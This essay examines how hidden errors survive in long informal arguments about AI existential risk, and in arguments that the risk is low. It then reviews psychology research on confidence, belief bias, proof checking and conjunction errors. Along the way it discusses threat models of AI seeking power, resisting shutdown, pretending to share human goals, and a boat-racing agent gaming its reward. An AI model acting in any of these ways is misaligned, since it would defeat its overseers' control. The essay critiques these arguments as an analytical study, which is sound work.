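# Finding Hidden Errors in Long Informal Arguments about Advanced AI Risk

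## What a long informal argument about AI risk is, and how it can hide an error

The case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe consists mostly of informal arguments, as does the case that it will not. An informal argument is a chain of reasons in ordinary language, not in a formal system that would let a machine check each step. Some arguments about AI risk run to fifty pages, and others fill a book. They mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, so readers can seldom check the conclusion against the facts and have to judge the reasoning instead.

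Logicians call the reasons in an argument its premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose someone at a bus stop reasons that every number 12 bus stops at the hospital and this is a number 12, so it will stop at the hospital. If the night buses on the route skip the hospital, the first premise is false, so the argument is valid but not sound. The conclusion may still be true, because this bus may be one that stops there, so finding a fault in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false.

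Few flaws go unnoticed in an argument that short. A hidden error is a flaw that neither the author nor ordinary readers have spotted, and long arguments have far more places for one.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out one of the most explicit of the long arguments. Its conclusion is that AI systems may cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In plain words, the six premises are that by 2070:

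1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
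4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with more than a trillion dollars of damage in all.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and later gives each a probability. The list's logic is hard to fault, since the catastrophe happens if all six claims are true. But that is easy to achieve, because almost any conclusion follows from premises that include every step leading to it. The arguments for the premises themselves are in the prose. Carlsmith spends about sixteen pages just on the difficulty of alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its designers intend, and the arguments in those pages are much less tidy than the list.

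### Kinds of hidden error

The simplest kind of error is a false premise. Many accounts of AI risk picture a machine that receives a crude instruction and carries it out literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it has enough patients for its trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we shouldn't assume a superintelligent system would need its goals in such a primitive form. Thorstad put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, already an old model, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This counts against the picture of a literal-minded machine, but less against Carlsmith's third premise, which also covers systems that understand what people want and pretend to share it. An answer in a chat window is better evidence of what a system understands than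 of what it would do with real power in reach.

A word can also change its meaning between steps. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the "orthogonality thesis", is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means the kind of general ability humans have, at a higher level. In the second it means skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. Read that way, the argument is invalid. If "intelligence" means general ability throughout, Müller and Cannon expect the orthogonality thesis to fail, since a mind with our full range of abilities could reflect on its goals and revise them.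 If it means goal-reaching skill throughout, they doubt the claim about losing control, because chess programs have superhuman skill of this sort and aren't a threat to anyone.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that both premises need only goal-reaching skill. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can consider a different goal, but it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. So it keeps its goal except in special cases, such as a threat from a stronger machine. Häggström allows that the question is less settled if there are objective moral truths. The disagreement shows that whether a word has changed meaning between premises can depend on a substantive question, in this case whether a very capable mind that reflects on its goals would end up changing them.

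Missing steps are harder to see, because a sympathetic reader supplies them without noticing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that certain things, including power, would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, an idea called instrumental convergence. Thorstad finds two gaps in it. The first is that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, since other things matter too. The second is that an agent that seeks some power won't necessarily seek enough to disempower humanity for good, as Carlsmith's conclusion requires. Someone may be able to fill these gaps with an argument about the goals that AI training actually produces. Until then, the argument lacks the steps needed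 to get from a near-truism to an alarming prediction.

An argument that neglects an alternative can overstate or understate the risk. Carlsmith notes that collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the work that seems to require a planning agent, which would lower the risk. He also notes that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. These possibilities would raise the risk, because a catastrophe could then happen even if one of the six premises were false. Carlsmith identified these alternatives, but the argument could still hide an error if it depends on overlooking one that nobody has written down.

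Two steps in an argument may look like separate supports but depend on the same unstated assumption. In a survey of the debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence both assume that AI systems will have goals. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. If he is right, both theses become irrelevant to the question together. A reader who had treated them as two independent reasons for worry would have counted the assumption about goals twice.

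Finally, an author may prove a result about an idealised model and apply it to the real world. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in 2021 with a theorem about agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, and proved that an action that keeps more options open is best in at least as many shufflings as one that closes them off. In the model, shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so the agent does better to avoid it in most shufflings. Turner and colleagues took this as a reason to expect capable real agents to resist being switched off, and conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

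Thorstad accepts the theorem and disputes only the few sentences that connect the model to real machines. A real agent has one set of values, which comes from its training and not from a random draw. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, in each of which the machine counts sheep. This network offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most shufflings of values favour going in and staying there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or counting options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do.

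### Why the errors last

The person at the bus stop learns within minutes whether their reasoning was right. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, which is a short wait for this subject. If the argument is right, the catastrophe it predicts will be what confirms it.

Some of the premises can be tested against evidence sooner. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found many real cases of AI systems meeting an objective as literally specified but not as intended. But several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed said that such cases were only a small part of their reasons for concern. One guessed at a split of 60% for theoretical arguments and 40% for examples, and admitted to more or less inventing the figures. When a concern rests mostly on theoretical arguments, an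 experiment with contrary results can remove little of its support.

The people best placed to check these arguments also tend to agree with them already. Hadshar interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk, and no sceptics, because there was no money for a representative sample and specialists knew the evidence. Such interviews are a sensible way to learn what the evidence is, but they are unlikely to reveal an assumption that all the specialists share. Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem: the friends and colleagues who discussed these issues with him most were heavily selected for being worried about them. He also suspects that visions of the future of this type usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed.

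Length probably also makes errors harder to notice. Carlsmith's report has more than 180 footnotes, and few readers will read the hundredth as carefully as the first. Some errors are inconsistencies between passages. For example, Müller and Cannon compare two senses of "intelligence" from different works by Bostrom, a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. Each definition is reasonable in its own context, so a reader has to remember one while reading the other to suspect a problem.

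Mathematics has largely escaped this last difficulty. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, without anyone having to keep the whole proof in mind.

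People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give a complicated formula that name and then prove something else. Experts had already vetted the definition used for the Riemann hypothesis. But no one has an agreed formal definition of "seeks power" or "disempowers humanity", so for arguments about AI risk, nearly all of the checking is the kind that Lean leaves to human judgment.

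### Arguments that the risk is low

Reassuring arguments are also chains of informal reasoning, often about the same unbuilt systems, and they go wrong in the same ways. One common argument is that people design AI and so control what it is like, and that companies will make their systems safe because a catastrophe would be bad for business. The missing step is showing that companies that want safe systems can build them. Bales and colleagues give the example of a program rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win the race, but it steered in circles collecting points and never won. The claim about business is also doubtful because, as Carlsmith notes, the greatest harm from such a failure would be to the long-term future, which no company includes in its accounts.

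*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three arguments of this sort from public debate and finds conceptual ambiguities in what critics of existential risk have written. The paper focuses on arguments that academics had paid little or no attention to, so few people had been looking for the mistakes.

Arguments by careful sceptics can hide errors too. Müller and Cannon rely on the idea that a generally intelligent machine would reflect on its goals and might give up a monstrous one. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history threatened whole populations without ever giving up such goals. Thorstad draws on formal work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, which suggests that few dangerous subgoals are useful for most ends. According to Bales and colleagues, Gallow's negative results assume that an AI system's desires are drawn at random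 from all possible desires. Thorstad objects to a very similar idealisation in Turner's theorem, although in Gallow's work it supports a more reassuring conclusion.

AI companies now argue that their own products pose little risk, in risk reports and in safety cases (structured written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined parts of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As in the bus example, the conclusion may be correct even though part of the reasoning is wrong.

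An error in a company's argument can also hide in evidence that outsiders may not see, which is not true of Carlsmith's argument. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared what Anthropic wrote in public and in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Its private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

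Outside review is limited by what the reviewers have access to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in that position can catch a missing step or a word that shifts its meaning, but they are much less likely to catch a false premise, because the company supplied the facts.

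## Why feeling sure is weak evidence that an argument is valid

People checking an informal argument mostly choose which steps to examine closely by how sure they feel about each one. They don't recheck a step that seems obviously right, and by the time an author publishes fifty pages on AI risk, every step probably seems right to the author. Psychologists have tried to measure how well this feeling predicts correctness, using problems short enough to have a known answer.

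### Calibration and resolution

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions. Ana says she is 70% sure of every answer, and she gets seven right. Her calibration, the match between her stated confidence and how often she is right, is perfect. But she is equally confident in her right and wrong answers, so her confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. Ben gets five right. He is 95% sure of each of those and 85% sure of each of the five he gets wrong. His calibration is terrible, because he is 90% sure on average and right half the time. But his resolution, how well his confidence separates his right answers from his wrong ones, is perfect, so anyone who rechecks the five answers he is least sure of will find every mistake.

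To find a hidden error, a reader needs resolution, meaning confidence that is higher for sound steps than for flawed ones. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* reports that people usually err toward overconfidence. Readers who know they are overconfident can lower all their confidence ratings, but this won't help them identify which step to reread.

One common measure of resolution is gamma. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, excluding ties in confidence, gamma is the share in which the right answer got the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer did. Ben's gamma is 1. A gamma of 0 means that confidence is no better than a coin toss at picking out the right answer, and a negative gamma means it is worse.

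### Confidence in syllogisms

Much of this research uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about "all", "some" or "none" of a group. Logic determines whether the conclusion must follow from the premises, so the experimenter knows the correct answer.

In 2006 the psychologist Valerie Thompson and a co-author published two experiments in which people judged whether conclusions were valid and rated their confidence, twice for each problem, once quickly and once after more thought. Confidence had little or no correlation with accuracy. Extra time made people more confident but had little effect on their accuracy. People were also more confident when they already believed or disbelieved a conclusion than when it was neutral, although they were no more accurate on believable conclusions than on neutral ones. The results fit a model in which people decide quickly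 from superficial cues and then use slower thinking to justify the decision.

If this holds for longer arguments, rereading one's own draft is a poor way to test its logic. Strong opinions about AI, on either side, may also make readers more confident in their judgment of the logic without making that judgment more accurate.

*Metacognitive Judgments and Syllogistic Reasoning* (Bajšanski, Močibob and Valerjev, 2014) reports three experiments with a total of 166 psychology students, who were generally overconfident in all three. Their resolution, or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was low when they chose a conclusion from a list and when they predicted their performance after a quick look at the problem. It was better when they had to produce the conclusion themselves. Confidence might therefore be more reliable when people work out a step than when they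 recognise it on the page, though one experiment is weak support for this.

In *Meta-Reasoning*, a review of this research, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) conclude that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is modest on simple tasks and can be zero on challenging ones. So feeling sure is least useful on the hard steps of an argument, where a checker would most like to rely on it.

### Why confidence follows the common answer

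An odd result from the 1970s led the psychologist Asher Koriat to an explanation. He gave people pairs of opposites from languages they mostly did not know and asked, for example, which word meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They guessed right 58.1% of the time, a little better than chance. They also seemed to know when they were guessing well, since they were right 54% of the time when they called the answer a wild guess and 66% when they felt surest. It is hard to see how anyone could judge their own accuracy in a language they had never heard.

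Koriat then repeated the task with many word pairs on which most people guess wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong guesses than in their right ones. Their confidence tracked whatever made an answer attractive to most people. In the first study, the attractive answer was usually correct, so confidence had seemed to reflect knowledge.

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat tested the same idea on general knowledge. Forty-one students in Haifa answered 105 questions with two possible answers each, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat sorted the questions by how the group had answered. On 35 questions a clear majority was right, on 13 a clear majority was wrong, and on the other 57 neither answer had a clear majority.

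| Questions | Number | Average gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | −0.24 |
| All questions | 105 | 0.24 |

On the questions that misled most people, the students were right 22.9% of the time, but their average confidence was 69.2%. The better-informed half showed the same pattern. Koriat's consensuality principle is that confidence in an answer correlates with how many people would give it, and correlates with correctness only on questions that most people get right.

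The students did not know how anyone else had answered. Koriat's explanation is that people with similar backgrounds draw on similar clues. When most of the clues point one way, each person reaches the same answer quickly and would tend to give it again if asked later. That speed and consistency make the person feel sure. The students trusted their fast answers more than their slow ones on all three kinds of question, including the kind where the fast answers were more often wrong.

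Bajšanski, Valerjev and a colleague later found the same thing in logic. In one experiment people evaluated 24 syllogisms, and in the other they drew their own conclusions from 64 pairs of premises. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy was low. It was positive on problems where the most common answer was correct and negative where it was wrong. People were also less confident about premises from which the group drew a wide variety of conclusions.

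Suppose that exactly one of an argument's ten steps is faulty, and the author rechecks them in order from the one they feel least sure of to the one they feel most sure of. If confidence carried no information, the author would reach the faulty step after 5.5 checks on average. With Koriat's overall gamma of 0.24, it would take about 4.4. If the faulty step were the sort of thing most people get wrong, with a gamma of −0.24, it would take about 6.6, and checking in random order would be faster. Koriat's result is about trivia, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much confidence would help someone check an argument.

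### Belief bias and the feeling of rightness

The fault in this argument is easy to miss, and its conclusion is true: all cats are animals, and some animals live in people's houses, so some cats live in people's houses. Replacing cats with whales makes the fault obvious, although the form is the same and the premises are still true.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether one believes its conclusion. In the standard experiment, people judge whether syllogisms are valid. Some of the valid syllogisms have believable conclusions and some have unbelievable ones, and the same is true of the invalid syllogisms. People accept more valid syllogisms than invalid ones, so they pay some attention to the logic, but they also accept more syllogisms with believable conclusions.

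There are two main accounts of what happens. In one, a quick reaction to the conclusion comes before the slow work of logical analysis can start. In the other, which Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) favour in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people process belief and logic at the same time. On either account, readers are poorly placed to notice a gap in an argument whose conclusion they already accept, whether they expect AI to be catastrophic or find the idea ridiculous.

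Belief bias can be reasonable when an argument's premises are uncertain, because a very implausible conclusion is a fair reason to suspect that one of them is false. Readers go wrong when they treat that suspicion as evidence about a particular step, or when they don't check an argument at all because its conclusion is unsurprising and agreeable.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook proposed in 2011 that an intuitive answer comes with a "feeling of rightness", and that this feeling governs whether a person reconsiders. To test this, they had participants give the first answer that came to mind for each problem, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to answer again. They recorded how long the rethinking took and whether the answer changed. Wang and Thompson (2019) recount in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* that people who felt surer of their first answer spent less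 time rethinking it and changed it less often, across several kinds of task.

Feeling sure comes partly from speed. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found in two experiments that how fast a first answer came reliably predicted how right it felt. But a fast answer can come from a shortcut that doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is valid. For example, people often expect the conclusion of a syllogism to use the same word as the less informative premise, so if one premise begins with "all" and the other with "some", a conclusion with "some" sounds right. In the 2011 experiments, people responded to such conclusions faster, felt surer about them and reconsidered them less.

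Wang and Thompson tried to separate the effect of feeling right from the effect of answering quickly. After answering a syllogism, people saw an irrelevant high or low percentage, then rated how right their answer felt. The percentage shifted their ratings but didn't affect whether they wanted to try the problem again. When their answers were slow, people gave lower ratings and more often wanted to try again. So people may stop mainly because an answer came easily, and the feeling of rightness may be more a by-product than the cause.

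Familiarity is another cue, which Ackerman and Thompson describe as a strong influence on confidence that need not reflect how hard a problem is. This is a problem for the debate about AI risk because the same few arguments have circulated for years. Someone who has read the argument from instrumental convergence many times will find its step from "power would be useful" to "agents would seek it" very easy to accept. Hearing many times that people can always shut an AI down makes that claim easy to accept too.

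### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way, and their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

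Other researchers have reported this "illusion of explanatory depth" in children and in expert adults. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total. One possible cause, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people credit themselves with knowledge they could easily get elsewhere. A reader who knows that someone has written a long report on how AI could take over, or a long rebuttal, could easily feel that they know the details too.

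Arguments about AI risk depend heavily on causal stories, such as "the system would copy itself to other computers and gather resources" or "the company would notice and shut it down." Both are easy to follow in a single sentence, but Rozenblit and Keil's result gives reason to expect that many people who find one of them clear would get stuck if they had to write out the next five steps.

### Students and mathematicians checking proofs

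A syllogism has only one inference. Checking a written proof is the closest well-studied task to checking a whole argument. A proof has several steps and usually leaves some of the reasons for them unstated.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking a course on how to write proofs. Each read four short arguments that earlier students had written to prove that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 3, then so is the number. Only one of the arguments was a proof. The students' first judgments were right 46% of the time, wrong 25% of the time and "unsure" for the rest, which Selden and Selden thought was about as good as guessing.

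The argument that fooled the students most was circular. It starts by assuming that n² is a multiple of 3. The next line is n = 3m, which means that n is a multiple of 3, the claim to be proved. Some correct algebra follows. Four of the eight students called this a proof at first, and only two rejected it. One said she liked it and could "see it better than the rest". The students mostly looked for local slips, such as a misused letter, and not for faults in the overall structure.

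By the end of the interviews, 81% of their judgments were right. Part of the gain may be luck, because they could no longer answer "unsure" in the last round. They had also reread the four arguments together and talked to an interviewer, who kept asking questions but never revealed which arguments were correct. One student first thought the circular argument was a proof, but changed her mind after some questions and half a minute of silence. She identified the fault when the interviewer asked where the m had come from.

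In Thompson's syllogism experiments, more time raised confidence but did little to improve accuracy. Selden and Selden's study suggests that pointed questions may help where more time alone does not. This still needs testing, because the study had only eight students, no comparison group, and an interviewer who was also the students' teacher.

Experts do much better, at least on clear mistakes. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave six short arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University and tracked their eye movements. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 judgments, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54. Both groups took about the same time overall, but the mathematicians spent a smaller share of it on formulae (45% against 55%) and looked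 back and forth more between neighbouring lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other.

The mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the remaining three arguments. Five of the 12 accepted an argument from Selden and Selden's set that goes directly from "n times n equals 3x" to "so 3 divides n". Selden and Selden had rejected it because filling that gap would amount to proving the theorem. A mathematician knows that the step is true, and some who accepted the argument may have supplied the reason themselves. Others may have noticed the gap and thought it was small enough to allow.

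In a follow-up study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept their view after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. If so, some of these disagreements are about how much an author may leave out, rather than about something one side overlooked.

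The disagreement has limits. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might see them differently.

### How much information the feeling does carry

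Confidence is still some evidence of correctness. Koriat's overall gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was positive even though he deliberately included deceptive questions. On an ordinary quiz, where the popular answer is usually right, people's confidence is a fair guide to which of their answers are correct. The same should be true of ordinary factual claims in a long argument.

People also show some sensitivity to logic even when they get the answer wrong. Wim De Neys and other psychologists have found that people take longer and feel less sure when a problem's logic conflicts with what they believe, even if they give the biased answer. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, found that people were more confident in their judgments of valid syllogisms than of invalid ones, whether or not the conclusions were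 believable. Some researchers infer from such results that people have "logical intuitions", a quick and automatic grasp of whether a conclusion follows.

Recent work casts doubt on the inference from feeling sure that an argument is valid to its being valid. One of the main findings used to support that inference is that an argument's validity interferes with people's judgments of whether its conclusion is believable. In *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues argue that the intuition behind this effect isn't a response to logic itself. *Are logical intuitions only make believe* re-examines an earlier finding that people like valid conclusions better than invalid ones. In the original experiment, all the invalid conclusions also had wording that clashed with the premises. Five new experiments reproduced the effect, but it disappeared once the researchers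 controlled for such surface features.

In everyday reasoning, arguments that sound right may be valid often enough for feeling sure to be useful evidence. But a hidden error is by definition one that ordinary readers have missed, so it is likely to be in a step that sounds right.

Training helps with part of the problem. Thompson and a colleague taught people what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and that the same premises can often describe more than one situation. The training made them more accurate, and they estimated their overall score better than untrained people did. It helped them less in telling which problems they were likely to get wrong, so they became a bit more like Ana in the earlier example, who knows how many mistakes to expect but not where they are.

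### From short problems to long arguments

Nobody can run these experiments on the main arguments about AI risk, because there is no answer key for which ones are valid. Applying the results to them takes some guesswork, since they differ from the tested arguments in ways that could make feeling sure either stronger or weaker evidence of validity.

Some differences favour the long argument. Its author has had months to think, cares about the answer, and has usually shown drafts to other people, whereas the typical participant in this research is a student who will never see the problem again. The mathematicians' perfect record on clear mistakes shows how much expertise can help. Few arguments about AI risk are presented as strict proofs, so they can withstand some faults that would invalidate a proof.

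But mathematicians have advantages that people writing about AI lack. Selden and Selden point out that a mathematical definition creates the concept it defines, so it can't be inaccurate. Everyday definitions, including those of "power-seeking" and "intelligence", describe things that already exist, so they can be incomplete or wrong. Mathematicians also learn what a mistake feels like from years of having their proofs marked and refereed. People who argue about the long-term effects of AI get hardly any such feedback. Participants in the experiments mostly judged one inference at a time, while a reader of a long argument also has to judge how likely it is that many plausible steps are all true, which people tend to overestimate.

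Koriat's principle seems the most likely of these findings to carry over, because it concerns where confidence comes from rather than a particular kind of problem. It also affects how much weight a group's agreement deserves. If several people have learned about AI risk from the same books and friends, the same steps will come easily to all of them. They will all feel sure and agree with each other, but the clues they share explain both, so their confidence and agreement aren't separate pieces of evidence. Carlsmith worried that the people who discussed his report with him were selected for being concerned about AI. The same worry applies to a department where everyone thinks the subject is science fiction.

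Hesitation is probably more useful to a checker than confidence. When a step feels slow or slightly off, the reader may have half noticed a conflict, and a second look takes little time. The hesitation will often be a false alarm, because unfamiliar terms also weaken the feeling of rightness, and newcomers to the debate will stumble over sound steps as well as bad ones. But they will also stumble over some problems that people familiar with the debate stopped noticing years ago.

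## Why chains of plausible steps are judged too likely

A conjunctive argument holds only if all of its claims are true. It can't be more likely to hold than its least likely claim, and it is usually much less likely. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect how likely the others are, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their individual probabilities. Two independent claims that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true (0.9 × 0.9).

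| Independent steps | Each 95% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

If ten independent steps are each 90% likely, a reader would call every one plausible, but the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. Steps in real arguments are seldom independent. Multiplying still works if each figure is the chance that a step is true given that the earlier ones are, though people find those chances hard to judge. The product is also only the chance that this particular chain holds, and the conclusion might be true for some other reason.

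### Bets, Linda and the forecasters

In the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambling on a single event and on a series of events. Suppose you could win a prize either if a coin lands heads or if you draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time. The coin is the slightly better bet, at 50% against 48%, but the 90% can make the marbles look safer. Bar-Hillel found that people's judgments of a series were biased towards the probability of the single events. They overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

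The conjunction fallacy is a cruder mistake, one that nobody needs arithmetic to spot. People make it when they judge two things to be more probable together than one of them is alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

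Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the mistake. Practising physicians judged a rare symptom combined with a typical one more likely than the rare symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons. Statistical training helped more, but 36% of a group of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake about Linda.

The forecasts that Tversky and Kahneman collected are closer to arguments about AI. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended that year. The geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for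 both events. Students similarly gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could have compared the two and taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The forecasters who gave the lower figure may not have thought of an invasion. That would be a more forgivable mistake than ignoring the logic of "and", but the group would still have rated one route to a suspension as more likely than all the routes combined.

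### Taking the best guess as certain

Other psychologists of the period studied inference in stages, where one uncertain conclusion becomes the evidence for the next. Schum (1973), introducing a journal issue on the subject, described how long the chains from observations to the main hypothesis can be. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) is named after a shortcut people might take along such a chain, which is to treat the most likely answer at one stage as certain at the next.

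Suppose there is a 70% chance of rain, and an 80% chance that the umpire calls off a cricket match if it rains. If it stays dry, the match goes ahead, so the chance that it is called off is 56%. Someone who assumes it will rain will put the chance at 80%. In a chain of four steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones happen, the same mistake gives 80% for the whole chain, when the correct figure is 41%.

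A book can lead readers to judge a chain of plausible steps too likely even when no single chapter is careless. The writer may argue in chapter two that a claim is likely, with all the proper hedges, and then treat it as settled in chapter three.

### What produces the error

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people answer an easier question than the one they are asked. In Linda's case, people judge how well a description resembles her, which Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness, and a feminist bank teller resembles her better than a bank teller does. In forecasts, a causal link has a similar effect, since an invasion makes a diplomatic rupture easy to explain. They tested this by asking 115 students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When a new group was asked about one man's heart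 attack and an unrelated man's age, the figure fell to 29%. The separate probabilities hadn't changed, but the age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

In *Linda is not a bearded lady*, Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009) proposed a rival explanation, that people take a weighted average of the parts' probabilities when they should multiply them. A later version of the formula gives the lower probability a weight of 0.8 and the higher one 0.2. For two events with probabilities of 50% and 80%, it gives 56%, while multiplying gives 40%.

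In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) tested the formula on 29 students in Basel, who learned the contents of several boxes of marbles by watching draws from them. The students overestimated the chance of a single draw by only 3 percentage points on average, but overestimated the chance of a pair of draws by 18. Watching more draws made their estimates for single boxes more accurate but left the error on pairs almost unchanged, at 17 points, so knowing the individual chances better did little to correct how the students combined them.

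Writing the numbers down reduced the error more. In a second experiment, students who worked from memory overestimated the probability of pairs by 20 points on average, while those who could see their own estimates for the single draws overestimated it by 8.

Averaging the probabilities of the steps causes a small error in a two-step chain but a large one in a long chain. Ten steps at 90% have an average of 90%, but the probability that all ten hold is only 35%. Five steps at 95%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 70% have an average of 85% and a product of 43%. Adding a sixth step at 95% raises the average to 87% but lowers the product to 41%, so an author could make a story more convincing by adding a likely step, even though the addition makes the story less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman noticed lawyers doing this when they fill in a guess about the motive.

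People may also start from the chance of a single step and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If each of an argument's ten steps is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole argument is about 35% likely, so a reader who starts at 90% and comes down to 70% is still at twice the right figure. *Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) reports that when people judged risks that build up over several years, some averaged, some anchored, many added the risks up, and hardly anyone used the correct rule.

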